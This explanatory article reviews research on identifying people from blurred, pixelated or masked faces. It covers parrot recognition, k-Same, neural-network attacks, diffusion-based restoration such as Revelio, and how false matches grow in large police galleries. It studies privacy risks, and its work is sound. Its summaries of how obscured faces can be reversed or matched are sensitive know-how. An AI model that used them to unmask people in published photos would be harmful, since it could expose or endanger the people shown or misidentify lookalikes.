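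Graded answers would avoid the problems with Unsure and with ArcFace's threshold. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) uses them in a test with 84 pairs and 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. The people rated how certain they were that two pictures showed the same person, and the network's similarity score served as its rating. Researchers can then calculate how often a randomly chosen mated pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-mated pair. Guessing gives 50%, and the result doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line between yes and no. To learn how a system would behave in use, researchers should set its threshold on images as small as the probes.

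Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016) found in *Enhancing CCTV* that pixelation made both people and computer systems less accurate, and that averaging several pixelated images of a person helped both. A model that combines many video frames should therefore be compared with people who have seen the same frames.

Which people and models to compare depends on the question. To learn whether friends or software could identify the person in a published picture, researchers would need to compare people who know that person with a model adapted to small faces. For police work, they would need to test face examiners on real camera footage. Merino and colleagues tested untrained people who did not know the subjects and a model that had not been adapted to small faces, so their experiment is a useful baseline for both questions but does not directly answer either.

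## Can a model trained on blurred faces name the person?

A model trained on blurred or pixelated faces can often name the person if it already has labelled photographs of everyone the picture might show. With such photographs, researchers have named most of the faces in collections of 40 and 530 people from pictures with fewer than 200 distinct pixels. The method is older than modern neural networks, and its first results were partly due to how the researchers set up the test.

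### Matching obscured faces to obscured faces

*Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (Newton, Sweeney and Malin, 2003; journal version 2005) introduced the term "parrot recognition". The researchers compared it with "naive" recognition, in which the attacker matches an obscured image against a gallery of clear photographs. They used Eigenfaces, a 1991 recognition method that describes each face by how it differs from an average face. They picked 200 people at random from FERET, a US Army collection of posed portraits, and cropped each face to 99 × 134 pixels.

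| Treatment of the face | Named correctly, clear gallery | Named correctly, gallery treated the same way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Black bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| Black patch over the eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face black | 0% | 0% |

A black bar defeated the naive attacker and gave no protection at all against the parrot. Pixelation barely troubled either.

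These rates are so high because the probe and the gallery image were the same photograph. Newton and colleagues did this on purpose, to keep other weaknesses of face recognition out of the test. Eigenfaces always matches a photograph to itself, but it gets only a little over 70% right when the two portraits are different ones taken within five minutes of each other. In the parrot test, each masked photograph had an identical copy in the gallery, so any treatment that left the 200 pictures distinguishable would have scored 100%, including pixelation that reduced each face to a grid of about 4 × 5 squares.

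Later experiments by members of the same group used different photographs for the probes and the gallery. *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification* (Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, 2005) used portraits of 833 people and a clear gallery. With faces 81 pixels wide, an Eigenfaces-type recogniser still named about 70% of the probes after pixelation with 15-pixel blocks, or after Gaussian blur with σ = 25. The pixelation result is surprisingly high, since such blocks leave only about five squares across the face. In 2006, the group got only 40% with smaller blocks of 8 pixels, using 275 people from the same collection and the same type of recogniser. The earlier probes may have resembled their gallery photographs unusually closely, or the group may have prepared the images differently.

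The 2006 experiment in Gross, Sweeney and colleagues' *Model-Based Face De-Identification* also did not require knowing the block size in advance. A short program found the block width by counting runs of identical neighbouring pixels across and down the picture, then pixelated the gallery to match. Recognition was then better than on clear photographs at every block size except the largest, 16 pixels. Pixelation probably averaged away small differences in expression and alignment that confused this recogniser. Modern networks handle those differences much better, so they should gain less from pixelation.

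### Making several people share one face

Newton and colleagues responded to parrot recognition with k-Same, which gives k people the same face. The program takes one face, finds the k − 1 faces most similar to it, averages the k pictures pixel by pixel, and publishes the average in place of all k originals. It then removes those people from the list and starts again with the rest. With k = 3, if the pixels at the same spot in the three pictures have brightness 90, 100 and 110, all three become 100.

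The published copies are identical, so nothing in them can tell a recogniser which of the k people it is looking at. Whatever name it gives is right for at most one of the k copies, which limits its success to

1/k,

or 10% when k = 10. The proof covers any recogniser, including ones that nobody has built yet. Newton and colleagues also tested k-Same on 805 faces with k from 2 to 100, and recognition stayed below the limit.

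The proof assumes that each person appears only once in the set and that the attacker has only the face to go on. If two organisations separately process videos of the same person with k = 10, the program will probably average that person's face with different people's faces each time. An attacker who can link the two figures, perhaps by a coat, can look for a name that belongs to both groups, and there may be only one. Newton and colleagues warned that clothes, behaviour and companions could still identify people. They also pointed out that an attacker could identify all k people and act against the whole group. Wei and colleagues now set a stricter standard, under which a de-identified face should match no other real person either, so that nobody else is wrongly blamed. An average of similar faces could easily fail this standard.

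k-Same also damages the pictures. Averaging imperfectly aligned faces leaves ghostly double edges, and a neutral face can acquire a smile from its neighbours. The two papers by Gross and colleagues proposed remedies: forming the groups within one sex or expression, and averaging the settings of an adjustable face model instead of the pixels.

### Neural networks and 530 celebrities

In 2016, McPherson and colleagues repeated the parrot attack with neural networks. Their attacker might run a storage service that holds obscured photographs from a social network and want to know which users appear in them. The attacker has clear, labelled photographs of every candidate and can run the same obscuring tool on them. For each tool and setting, the researchers obscured a whole collection, trained a new network on part of it and tested the network on the rest. The network scored each person and named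 whoever scored highest, with no option to answer "none of these".

The larger collection, FaceScrub, has photographs of celebrities from online articles. McPherson and colleagues downloaded the 66,033 that were still available, converted them to greyscale and scaled them to 224 × 224 pixels. They set aside ten photographs of each person for testing, leaving about 115 per person for training. The smaller collection, from AT&T, has ten greyscale portraits of each of 40 people, at 92 × 112 pixels. They used eight portraits of each person for training and two for testing.

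The researchers made videos that showed each AT&T portrait for one second, uploaded them to YouTube, turned on its face blurring, and took five frames of each portrait from the result. The blurred patches grew lighter and darker from frame to frame even though the portraits did not move.

| Treatment | 530 celebrities | 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 95.0% |
| Blocks of 2 pixels | 71.5% | 95.0% |
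| Blocks of 4 pixels | 69.9% | 96.25% |
| Blocks of 8 pixels | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Blocks of 16 pixels | 57.6% | 96.25% |
| YouTube blur | not tested | 57.75% |
| Blind guess | 0.19% | 2.5% |

With blocks 16 pixels wide, a celebrity's face was in effect 14 × 14 pixels and an AT&T face about 6 × 7. At that block size, the network's five guesses included the right celebrity 72.2% of the time. When faces were blurred with YouTube's tool, the five guesses included the right person 85.75% of the time.

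The AT&T test had only 80 photographs, so the gap between 95% and 96.25% is a single photograph. The figure for YouTube's blur comes from 400 frames, five for each of the same 80 photographs. If the model tends to get all five frames of a photograph right or all five wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 69%.

McPherson and colleagues also attacked P3, a system that splits a JPEG photograph into a public part and an encrypted part. P3 encrypts the average brightness and strongest patterns of each small block, so mostly faint detail stays public. At the two settings its designers recommended, the network identified 40.0% and 31.2% of the celebrities, fewer than with the largest pixelation blocks. Pixelation does roughly the opposite of P3, keeping the average brightness and discarding the detail.

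### What did the 2016 experiment establish?

The experiment showed that a network can identify a person from a face reduced to a few dozen grey squares, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Everyone in the test was among the 530 people the network could name, and it had been trained on many other pictures of them treated with the same tool. McPherson and colleagues reported no false match rate, and the network would have given a stranger's blurred face one of the 530 names.

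The training and test photographs also came from the same collection, which the researchers split at random. One picture from a film premiere could therefore have been used for training and another, with the same hair, make-up and lighting, for testing. Some of the network's success may come from recognising the occasion rather than the face. An attacker with only old photographs of the victim would have a harder task.

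A result from research on small faces suggests that the closed list matters a lot. When Luevano and colleagues shrank faces to 14 pixels and kept the threshold fixed, every model they tested rejected more than 90% of the pairs that showed the same person. McPherson and colleagues' network correctly named more than half of the celebrities at a similar size. It had been trained on faces pixelated in the same way, but its task was also easier, because the right person only had to score higher than 529 others.

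McPherson and colleagues did not test people. They wrote that they were "at a complete loss" when they tried to identify the YouTube-blurred faces by eye, and they only supposed that people would struggle with the coarsest AT&T pixelation. They did not say whether they knew any of the 40 people or had clear portraits beside them. People would plausibly do badly, since viewers in experiments on matching strangers did little better than guess when a face was 8 pixels wide.

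People who knew the FaceScrub celebrities might have come close to the network's 57.6%. Viewers in earlier experiments named about half of the familiar faces they saw at similar resolutions, although the pictures and tasks differed.

### Where did the human score of "under 10%" come from?

Several news reports nevertheless gave a success rate for people. In *Nowhere to Hide*, a Popular Mechanics article, Thompson (2016) wrote that human guessers succeeded less than 10% of the time, citing the news site Quartz. But Quartz's *None of your pixelated or blurred information will stay safe* does not include that figure. It gives people a 0.19% chance of identifying a face, which is McPherson and colleagues' rate for blind guessing among 530 names. InsideHook's *Artificial Intelligence Can Unblur Pixelated Images* (2016) rounded this to a "human success rate" of 0.2%.

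None of these numbers comes from an experiment on people. The 10% figure may come from the same misunderstanding, because random guessing is right 10% of the time in McPherson and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits and on photographs of ten kinds of object.

The machine's score in these reports is misleading too. Quartz and InsideHook compared the human figure with the network's 71% accuracy on faces 224 pixels wide, pixelated in blocks of only 2 pixels. Most people would hardly notice such pixelation. Inverse's *Neural networks can see past pixelated blurred images* reported that the network scored 96% against YouTube's blur, but its actual score was 57.75%. The 96% was its score on pixelated portraits of the same 40 people.

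### Naming someone whose face is hidden

McPherson and colleagues obscured the whole picture, but in most published photographs the body, clothes and surroundings stay visible. Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *Faceless Person Recognition: Privacy Implications in Social Media*, used photographs from Flickr to measure how much these reveal about a person's identity. Their final test covered about 600 people, with about ten labelled pictures of each. The researchers covered heads with black or white, or blurred them to resemble YouTube's blurring tool.

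The system first processes each person separately. Seventeen neural networks describe the head, the body and the scene, and a simple classifier for each candidate combines the descriptions. The table gives the system's accuracy on a preliminary set of photographs, with networks trained on heads hidden in the same way. The labelled pictures come from the same events as the probe in the first column and from other days in the second.

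| Head in the picture | Same event | Different day |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% |
| Black | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Always naming the most common person | 1.0% | 4.65% |

When the photos were from the same day, the system identified people almost entirely by their clothes and surroundings, and blacking out the head lowered accuracy by only about 11 points. When they were from different days, the system named about twice as many people with blurred heads as with black ones. That 14-point difference is a fair measure of how much the blurred heads helped identify people. Training the networks on blurred heads accounted for about 5 of those points.

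The second stage uses links between photographs. The system chooses names for all the people in an album together, so as to maximise

(1/|V|) Σ φ(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) + (α/|E|) Σ [Yᵢ = Yⱼ] ψ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

Here V is the set of people in the pictures and E is the set of pairs. The first term measures how well each name Yᵢ fits the person Xᵢ. In the second term, ψ is the estimated probability that two figures show the same person, and it counts only if they receive the same name. The weight α was 100, and the system ignored pairs with a probability below 0.5.

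If a wedding guest's head is blacked out in one picture, the system can use another picture in the album that shows a woman with the same dress and build and a visible face. It can name her there and apply that name to the first picture. In the preliminary tests, with labelled pictures from other days and only one head blacked out, linking pictures this way raised accuracy from 15% to 39%. It brought little improvement when the person's head was blacked out in every picture, because the system had no visible face to identify.

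On the final set, with every head blacked out, the complete system named 71.3% of people when their labelled pictures came from the same event and 23.9% when they came from different events. With heads visible, it named 86.4% and 51.1%. A person with a visible face but no labelled pictures from the same event was therefore harder to name than one with a blacked-out head and several such pictures. Oh and colleagues advised users that it is better to have no tagged pictures from an event than to black out one's head in all of them. Their test was also closed-set and included only people who appeared repeatedly in the collection.

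The extra cues can help even when the head is visible. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017), a follow-up, describes a surfer in an unusual pose whom the system failed to recognise from head and body alone, but did recognise when it also used attributes such as age and sex.

Newer body-recognition networks depend less on clothes. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) trained four of them on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people, including many in changed clothing. An earlier study had found that blurring faces hardly affected this kind of recognition, but in five of its six collections each person always wore the same clothes. Metz and colleagues used two collections in which clothes changed and put a black box over every face that a detector found. Accuracy fell for all four networks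 on almost every measure, and fell more in the collection that was already harder. Hiding the face therefore removes useful information when clothes have changed, though the most accurate networks lost the least accuracy.

### Newer recognisers and longer lists

The percentages from 2003 to 2016 are now mainly of historical interest. McPherson and colleagues' network failed on a quarter of the clear celebrity photographs, and they said a better network would do more damage. According to Wei and colleagues, ArcFace is now the recogniser researchers use most often to test ways of hiding a face. Models of this kind produce embeddings, so an attacker can add a new person to the gallery with a single photograph instead of training a network on a hundred.

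The lists of candidates have also grown. On TinyFace, the best system described earlier ranked the right person first for 76.2% of probes, searching a gallery with about 300 times as many images as McPherson and colleagues had names. This test is also closed-set.

Parrot recognition may understate the risk of identification. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024), in *Fantômas*, argue that recognition networks were not designed for obscured faces, and that an attacker may do better by restoring a clear face first. Zhai and colleagues used parrot recognition as a baseline for their restoration attack on blurred faces.

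## Can a blurred face be restored, and is it the right face?

Software can turn almost any blurred face into a sharp one, but most of the restoration programs that researchers have tried on heavily blurred faces nearly always produce a face that doesn't match the person in the photograph. One system, Revelio, found the right person for 95.9% of its heavily blurred test pictures, but it had trained on other photographs of the same people, and its designers had applied the blur themselves.

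### How a model fills in the missing detail

A restoration program has to guess the detail that a heavy blur removed. Most recent programs do this with a generative model, a network that learns to produce new pictures resembling its training pictures. Revelio uses a type called a diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise to photographs until nothing else remains, and the network learns to remove the noise a little at a time. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a face that never existed.

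The network also needs the blurred photograph to restore a particular face. Zhai and colleagues trained Revelio's network on pairs of clear and blurred versions of the same pictures and gave it the blurred version at every step, which constrains the result to fit whatever detail survived the blur. If the blurred picture shows a wide jaw and a high hairline, the network produces a face with those features and fills in the rest from what it learned in training.

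Restoring the same blurred picture from a different random start gives a different face. When Zhai and colleagues restored one heavily blurred picture many times, some results closely resembled the person and others looked quite different. Someone who sees only one restored picture can't tell whether it resembles the person.

PULSE, an enlargement program from 2020, shows the same problem from another side. It looks for a generated face that turns into the small input picture when shrunk. Many faces pass that test. In extreme cases the sharpened face has a different sex or a very different age from the real one, as Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*

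### Ninety-seven blurred celebrities

Zhai and colleagues tested Revelio on CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 high-quality celebrity photographs. They trained the network on 28,000 of these, showing 6,084 people, and used the same 28,000 as the gallery to search. For the main test, they took 97 other photographs of 50 of those people, at 256 × 256 pixels, and blurred them with the light and heavy settings described earlier.

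Revelio first restores each blurred picture 50 times. Ordinary face recognition software then finds the closest gallery photograph to each result, and Revelio chooses the name that comes up most often. Finally, the network trains a little more on gallery photographs of the chosen person and produces a final picture.

The table compares Revelio with other methods on the same 97 photographs. GFP-GAN and DifFace are programs for repairing damaged face pictures. Zhai and colleagues retrained Fantômas, a restoration network by Todt and colleagues, for each level of blur.

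| Method | Right person, light blur | Right person, heavy blur | Distance from the real face, heavy blur | FID, heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 38.1% | 0% | 1.50 | 290.5 |
| Parrot recognition | 60.8% | 51.5% | – | – |
| PULSE | 0% | 0% | 1.42 | 116.8 |
| GFP-GAN | 26.8% | 1.0% | 1.28 | 123.7 |
| DifFace | 37.1% | 1.0% | 1.26 | 99.9 |
| Fantômas, retrained | 35.0% | 8.0% | 1.16 | 134.6 |
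| Revelio | 100% | 95.9% | 0.64 | 40.0 |

The distance is the angle between the embeddings of the restored face and the original photograph, apparently in radians, so 0 would mean a perfect match and about 1.57 no similarity. FID measures how far a set of pictures departs from real photographs, regardless of who they show. GFP-GAN cut the FID of the heavily blurred pictures by more than half, making them look much more like photographs, but its restored faces led to the right person only once in 97 attempts.

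Restoring lightly blurred pictures sometimes made recognition less accurate. The recognition software found the right person for 38.1% of the pictures when they were still blurred, 26.8% after GFP-GAN had sharpened them, and none after PULSE. In sharpening the faces, these programs seem to have removed faint but correct details and added wrong ones.

Revelio's 95.9% comes from 93 correct matches in 97 pictures, with 6,084 people to choose from, so a random guess would almost always be wrong. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%. It should be somewhat wider, because matches for photographs of the same person probably tend to succeed or fail together. Zhai and colleagues attribute most of the errors to people with similar features and make-up.

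Parrot recognition named only about half of the people from the same blurred pixels, which suggests that the parrot model, a retrained ArcFace network, failed to use some of the information in them. A better parrot model might match Revelio, which also had the advantage of 50 attempts at each picture and a vote.

### Did Revelio restore the face or remember it?

In training, the network went through 28,000 pictures a thousand times, and these included other photographs of the people in the blurred pictures. Zhai and colleagues relied on this overlap. Diffusion models partly memorise their training pictures, so a network that has seen several photographs of an actress may reproduce her features when a blurred picture resembles her.

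This method is a good way to find a name, which may be all an attacker wants. But the restored picture is poor evidence, because it may resemble the gallery photographs simply because the network learned from them. The final stage adds to the problem by training on photographs of whoever won the vote. After a wrong vote, it would probably produce a better likeness of the wrong person, which would convince anyone who compared it with the gallery photographs.

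A second test used 97 photographs of 91 people who were not in the training set, some from CelebA-HQ and some from FFHQ, another collection of high-quality portraits. Without the final stage, which needs a named person, the average distance from the real face was 0.71 for people in the training set. For the new people, it was 0.86 when the system flagged them as missing from its gallery and 0.78 when it did not. The distance was at least 1.16 for every rival program, even though those programs were tested on people in Revelio's gallery. Most of Revelio's advantage therefore doesn't depend on having trained on photographs of the person, and probably comes from training on exactly this kind of blur.

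A distance of 0.86 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.65, well above the threshold of 0.356 that Merino and colleagues used with their ArcFace model. But Zhai and colleagues compared each restored face with the photograph they had blurred, which has the same pose, lighting and expression. The similarity to any other photograph of that person would be lower, and this can matter a lot. The retrained Fantômas network's distance of 1.16 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.40, also above 0.356, yet its faces led to the right person in only 8% of cases.

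Zhai and colleagues' example pictures make it plausible that friends or relatives could recognise someone from a restored face, but the researchers did not test this with anyone who knew the subjects.

### Noticing that the person is not there

Revelio can also report that a person is not in the gallery, which it does when none of the 50 restored versions is close enough to any gallery photograph. Zhai and colleagues tested this under heavy blur on the 97 photographs of new people and the 97 of people in the gallery. At the best threshold, the system reported 92% of the new people as absent, but also 12% of the people in the gallery.

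The rates 0.92 and 0.12 measure how well Revelio detects that a person is absent from the gallery, not how often it names people correctly. It would have given the wrong name to the remaining 8% of the new people, or about 8 photographs. It would also have wrongly treated about 12 photographs of people in the gallery as absent, which would lower the share it named correctly from 95.9% to between 84% and 88%, depending on whether those 12 included its earlier mistakes.

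Both error rates are probably a little too low, because Zhai and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results on the same photographs. The test is still a clear improvement on McPherson and colleagues' closed-set experiment.

### What if the blur is different?

An attacker usually doesn't know how strongly someone blurred a picture. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the kernel size, which sets the strength of the blur, from the blurred picture. They used 800 photographs for training and 100 for the final test, and the average error was 0.93. Kernel sizes are odd numbers, so the estimate was usually right or one step off, such as 35 or 39 when the true size was 37.

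Restoration tolerated larger errors than that. The network trained for K = 81 still gave good results when the true kernel size differed by up to 6. This test, on 50 photographs, measured how closely the restored pictures resembled the originals, not whether the software could still identify the person. Zhai and colleagues also broke the usual link between kernel size and σ by blurring with K = 27 and σ = 6. The estimator gave a kernel size of 39, and the network trained for K = 37 restored the face well. This makes sense because the standard σ for K = 37 is 5.9, and σ determines most of the effect of a blur.

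Other changes disrupted Revelio much more. The table shows how often it found the right person after Zhai and colleagues altered the lightly blurred pictures or used another kind of blur.

| Change | Right person |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Picture turned upside down | 87.6% |
| JPEG compression | 0% |
| Added random noise | 0% |
| Box blur (plain averaging) in place of Gaussian blur | 0% |
| JPEG compression, after further training on compressed pictures | 88.7% |

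The compression was the default level in a common image library. Most pictures on the web have been compressed to a similar degree, so a version of Revelio trained only on uncompressed files could fail completely on an ordinary news photograph. Further training on compressed pictures brought the score back to 88.7%. Zhai and colleagues didn't try similar training for noise or box blur, and they tested none of these changes under heavy blur, where the surviving detail is so faint that compression could do more lasting damage.

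All of the originals were clear, mostly frontal portraits of 256 × 256 pixels. A face in a street photograph might be only 64 pixels wide, and a kernel that heavily blurs one of these portraits would leave almost nothing of it except its average colours. But people usually choose the strength of a blur by eye, so a small face may well get a smaller kernel. The tests did not include pictures that people had blurred for real purposes with whatever tool they had.

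### Fifteen ways of hiding a face

In *Fantômas*, Todt and colleagues tested more broadly which methods of hiding a face a trained network can undo. They tested 15 methods on celebrity photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. For each method, they trained a fairly simple network to turn hidden faces back into clear ones, then used several recognition models to look for each restored face among 300 people. Each restoration network was trained on other people, so unlike Revelio it could not have memorized the 300.

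Eleven of the 15 methods turned out to be at least partly reversible. The table covers the main ones.

| Method | Setting | Result after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the picture into blocks and shuffling them | 32-pixel blocks | Almost as recognisable as the clear photograph |
| Turning random pixels grey | Half of all pixels | Close to perfect reversal |
| Random noise | σ = 200 | At least partly reversible |
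| Gaussian blur | K = 29 | Better than naive and parrot recognition, worse than clear photographs |
| Pixelation | 16-pixel blocks | Partly reversible |
| Pixelation with differential-privacy noise | 12-pixel blocks | Partly reversible |
| k-Same | k = 10 | At most 15% named correctly |
| Synthetic replacement (DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN) | – | At most 15% named correctly |

The methods that resisted re-identification replace the face. DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN generate a new one, and k-Same blends the face with others. Recognition scores of up to 15% still leave some risk, since a blind guess among 300 people would be right 0.3% of the time. Todt and colleagues also changed k-Same to average each face with nine similar ones from a separate group of people. Because those nine were not among the 300 candidates, k-Same's original limit of 1/k on the chance of a correct identification doesn't strictly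 apply.

A small amount of noise reduced Revelio's score to zero, but Todt and colleagues' network partly reversed far more noise because they had trained it on noisy pictures. Fantômas also did worse on blurred faces as its training pictures differed more from them. *Evaluating Image Obfuscation under DL-Assisted Privacy Attacks* found that the risk of identifying blurred celebrities grew with the attacker's background knowledge. But an attacker may not need real photographs to train a restoration network. When Todt and colleagues trained theirs on a large set of computer-generated faces, it worked almost as well on real ones for most methods.

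The Gaussian blur in these tests was slightly lighter than Zhai and colleagues' light setting, so the results do not contradict the 8% that Fantômas scored under heavy blur.

Restoring a face made recognition worse when the hidden part was completely gone. With a bar over the eyes, parrot recognition worked better on the incomplete face than on the restored one. The network had drawn plausible eyes, and the recognition models processed them like real ones. Todt and colleagues concluded that missing information is better for a recogniser than wrongly reconstructed information.

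Restoration also works on some newer protections, which alter a picture just enough to mislead recognition software while leaving it looking almost unchanged. Kashyap and Ali (2026), in *GAN-Invert*, trained a generative model against ten such methods and recovered the original faces with high accuracy. Because these methods keep most of the picture, restoring it takes much less guesswork than restoring a heavily blurred face.

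Todt and colleagues also compared their system with people, which McPherson and colleagues had not done. They showed 98 volunteers pairs of photographs, one clear and one with the face obscured, and asked whether both showed the same person. Three recognition models judged the same pairs after restoration. The models generally did better, but for most methods of obscuring the face their scores were within 0.15 of the volunteers', on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had a large lead only on shuffled blocks, which people can hardly read as a face. Volunteers did better on two methods, DeepPrivacy and one that rebuilds a picture from a sample of its pixels, but both volunteers and models scored poorly on these.

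This comparison has several weaknesses. Each method had only four pairs showing the same person, so the machine score is based on 12 decisions. Todt and colleagues calculated the scores from those pairs alone, so a viewer who always said yes would have scored perfectly. The volunteers could also answer "not sure", an option the machines lacked. The small gap is consistent with light blur leaving enough detail for people to use, but we can infer little from it about the coarse images on which ArcFace beat Merino and colleagues' viewers by 45 points.

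### Pixelation with a mathematical guarantee

One of the partly reversible methods, DP-Pix, comes with a formal proof of privacy. The survey *Face De-identification: State-of-the-art Methods and Comparative Studies* (Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a 2018 method. DP-Pix relies on differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a published result that nobody can be confident about small details of the data behind it.

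DP-Pix pixelates the picture and then adds a random number to each block's average. The numbers come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. Its scale, the average size of the numbers, is

255m / (b²ε).

Here b is the width of a block in pixels, and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more. The method guarantees that any two pictures differing in at most m pixels will be hard to tell apart after it is applied.

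The formula follows from how much the block averages can change. Turning one pixel from black to white raises its value by 255, which raises the average of the b² pixels in its block by 255/b². Changing m pixels shifts the averages by at most 255m/b² in total. Dividing this by ε gives a noise scale large enough that any published picture is at most e^ε times as likely to be produced from one original as from another that differs in at most m pixels.

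Todt and colleagues used b = 12, m = 16 and ε = 5. The noise scale is 255 × 16 / (144 × 5), or about 5.7 grey levels out of 255, and the two likelihoods can differ by a factor of up to 148. They also added the noise separately to the red, green and blue values, which triples the overall ε if a pixel changes in all three.

The guarantee covers two pictures that differ in up to 16 pixels, an area of 4 × 4, so it might hide a mole or an earring. It gives no useful protection for photographs of two different people, which differ in nearly all of their 50,176 pixels. Setting m, the number of differing pixels covered, to 50,176 would extend the guarantee to the whole picture, but the scale of the noise would then be almost 18,000 grey levels, which would wipe out the photograph.

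Noise of 5.7 levels barely hides a face. Suppose two candidates differ by 10 levels in each of 100 blocks. The noise may make any single block misleading, but its errors are independent and mostly cancel over all 100, so software can easily tell which candidate is closer. Any protection comes mainly from the pixelation. Todt and colleagues make a similar criticism of the method that turns random pixels grey. In its proof, two pictures are neighbours if they differ in one pixel, not if they show different people. The researchers also point out that differential privacy assumes unrelated data, but adjacent pixels in a photograph are closely related.

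### Restored faces in public

Members of the public have begun using restoration tools on people in the news. In January 2026, NPR reported that people online were trying to identify a US immigration agent who had fatally shot a woman. They had used AI tools to turn a picture of the agent's partly hidden face into a complete one, according to *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (anlen and Ivens, 2026). Its authors, who work for the human rights organisations WITNESS and Human Rights Watch, argue that the tools turned a picture never meant to reveal biometric data into one that could.

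The experiments give reason to doubt that the generated face was the right one. A face covering completely hides the nose, mouth and jaw, so the tool has to invent them, much as Todt and colleagues' network invented eyes behind a bar. anlen and Ivens do not report that anyone compared the generated face with the agent's real one. Searching with the generated face would turn up people who resemble it, and they would then be in danger as much as the agent.

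Hany Farid, a specialist in media forensics, told anlen and Ivens about an older case in which the reversal was reliable. Nearly 20 years ago, a criminal posted photographs of himself with his face twisted into a spiral. Reversing the effect in Photoshop, the program that had produced it, revealed the face and led to an arrest. A spiral mostly moves pixels without changing their values, so undoing it involves little guessing. Similarly, a program could put the shuffled blocks in Todt and colleagues' tests back in order once it had learned the arrangement.

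anlen and Ivens also ran a test of their own. They took a published photograph of two children with blurred faces and put it through commercially available AI tools for refocusing pictures. Plausible faces appeared. They do not say that these were the children's real faces, and they report no comparison with an unblurred original, so the test shows how easily anyone can now get the sharp, plausible face, and leaves open whether it was the right one.

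They argue that even a wrong face can do harm, because it suggests the child's age, sex and ethnicity and so narrows the search. This is reasonable if the blurred picture still shows those traits, as lightly blurred ones usually do. Under heavier blur, the restored face's age and sex may be guesses too.

### Do sharper pictures help human viewers?

A restored face might still help a person who knows the subject, even if recognition software gains nothing from it. Velan and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that makes forensic video analysis software, tested this with photographs of 30 world-famous people, such as Angela Merkel and Tom Hanks. They shrank 14 of the faces to 20 × 20 pixels and 16 to 32 × 32. They then enlarged each face eightfold, once with ordinary interpolation, which gives a smooth, blurry picture, and once with a super-resolution neural network (SRFlow for the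 smaller faces and GLEAN for the larger ones).

The 135 participants typed the name of each person or left the answer blank, with no time limit and no list of names. Each participant saw half of the faces interpolated and half sharpened, and never saw the same celebrity twice. The sharpened pictures looked much better, but overall they did not make the faces considerably easier to recognize, and participants recognized some faces better from the blurry version.

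The two versions of the survey drew 102 and 33 responses, so the comparison for any one face is uneven. Both networks date from 2020 or 2021, and newer ones produce more faithful pictures. The celebrities' faces were also the kind that such networks might have been trained on, which should have helped.

Velan and colleagues suggest that the result may occur because generative models tend to produce average-looking faces, without the odd ears or uneven eyes that make a real person easy to pick out. They cite research in which people judged generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real people. A sharpened face can therefore look convincing but lack the details a friend would recognize.

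Sharpening could be riskier for strangers' faces, because a viewer comparing two photographs has no memory of the person to check an invented feature against. Merino and colleagues found that people remained fairly confident about pictures too coarse to judge, and a clear but wrong face might make them more confident. Velan and colleagues' survey collected only names, so it can't show whether sharpening made people more confident in wrong answers.

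## Do laboratory matches carry over to a search among millions?

A model that correctly identifies a blurred face among 40 or 530 people may fail to identify it in a national database of millions. The image gets the same score against the right person in both searches, but the larger database contains far more strangers who resemble the blurred face.

### How false matches multiply

When a system compares a probe separately with each of N gallery images, every comparison with a stranger is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns at least one:

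1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ,

where FMR is the false match rate. The average number of false matches is N × FMR. The table uses a rate of 1 in 10,000, which Merino and colleagues set for ArcFace.

| Images in the gallery | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 530 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 12,500 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 49 million | 4,900 | Practically certain |

In the case of Robert Williams, described below, Michigan's state police searched a gallery of about 49 million images. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search of that size would produce about 4,900 false matches, more than any police force could investigate for each photograph. A rate of 1 in 1 million would still produce about 49, and limiting false matches to one in every ten searches would require a rate of about 1 in 490 million.

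A strict threshold removes few correct matches when the photographs are clear. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, note that modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of mated pairs (two images of the same person) at false match rates below 1 in a million, on images typical of government use. When the face is very small, the right person's score may already be low, so a stricter threshold could remove that person along with the strangers.

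The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, which is only roughly true. It also doesn't fit every product. According to NIST, a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some adjust their scores so that false positives do not increase with the size of the gallery. This adjustment limits false positives but adds no detail to a low-resolution probe image.

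Investigators can avoid thresholds by asking for the highest-scoring candidates, but the right person's rank then depends on the size of the gallery. Suppose 1 stranger in 10,000 would score higher than the right person against a blurred probe. The right person would almost certainly rank first in a gallery of 530 people, but about 4,900 strangers would rank higher in a gallery of 49 million images. To appear in the top 243 of that larger gallery, the length of each list in the Williams case, the right person would need a score that only about 1 stranger in 200,000 could beat.

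### Falling scores for the right person

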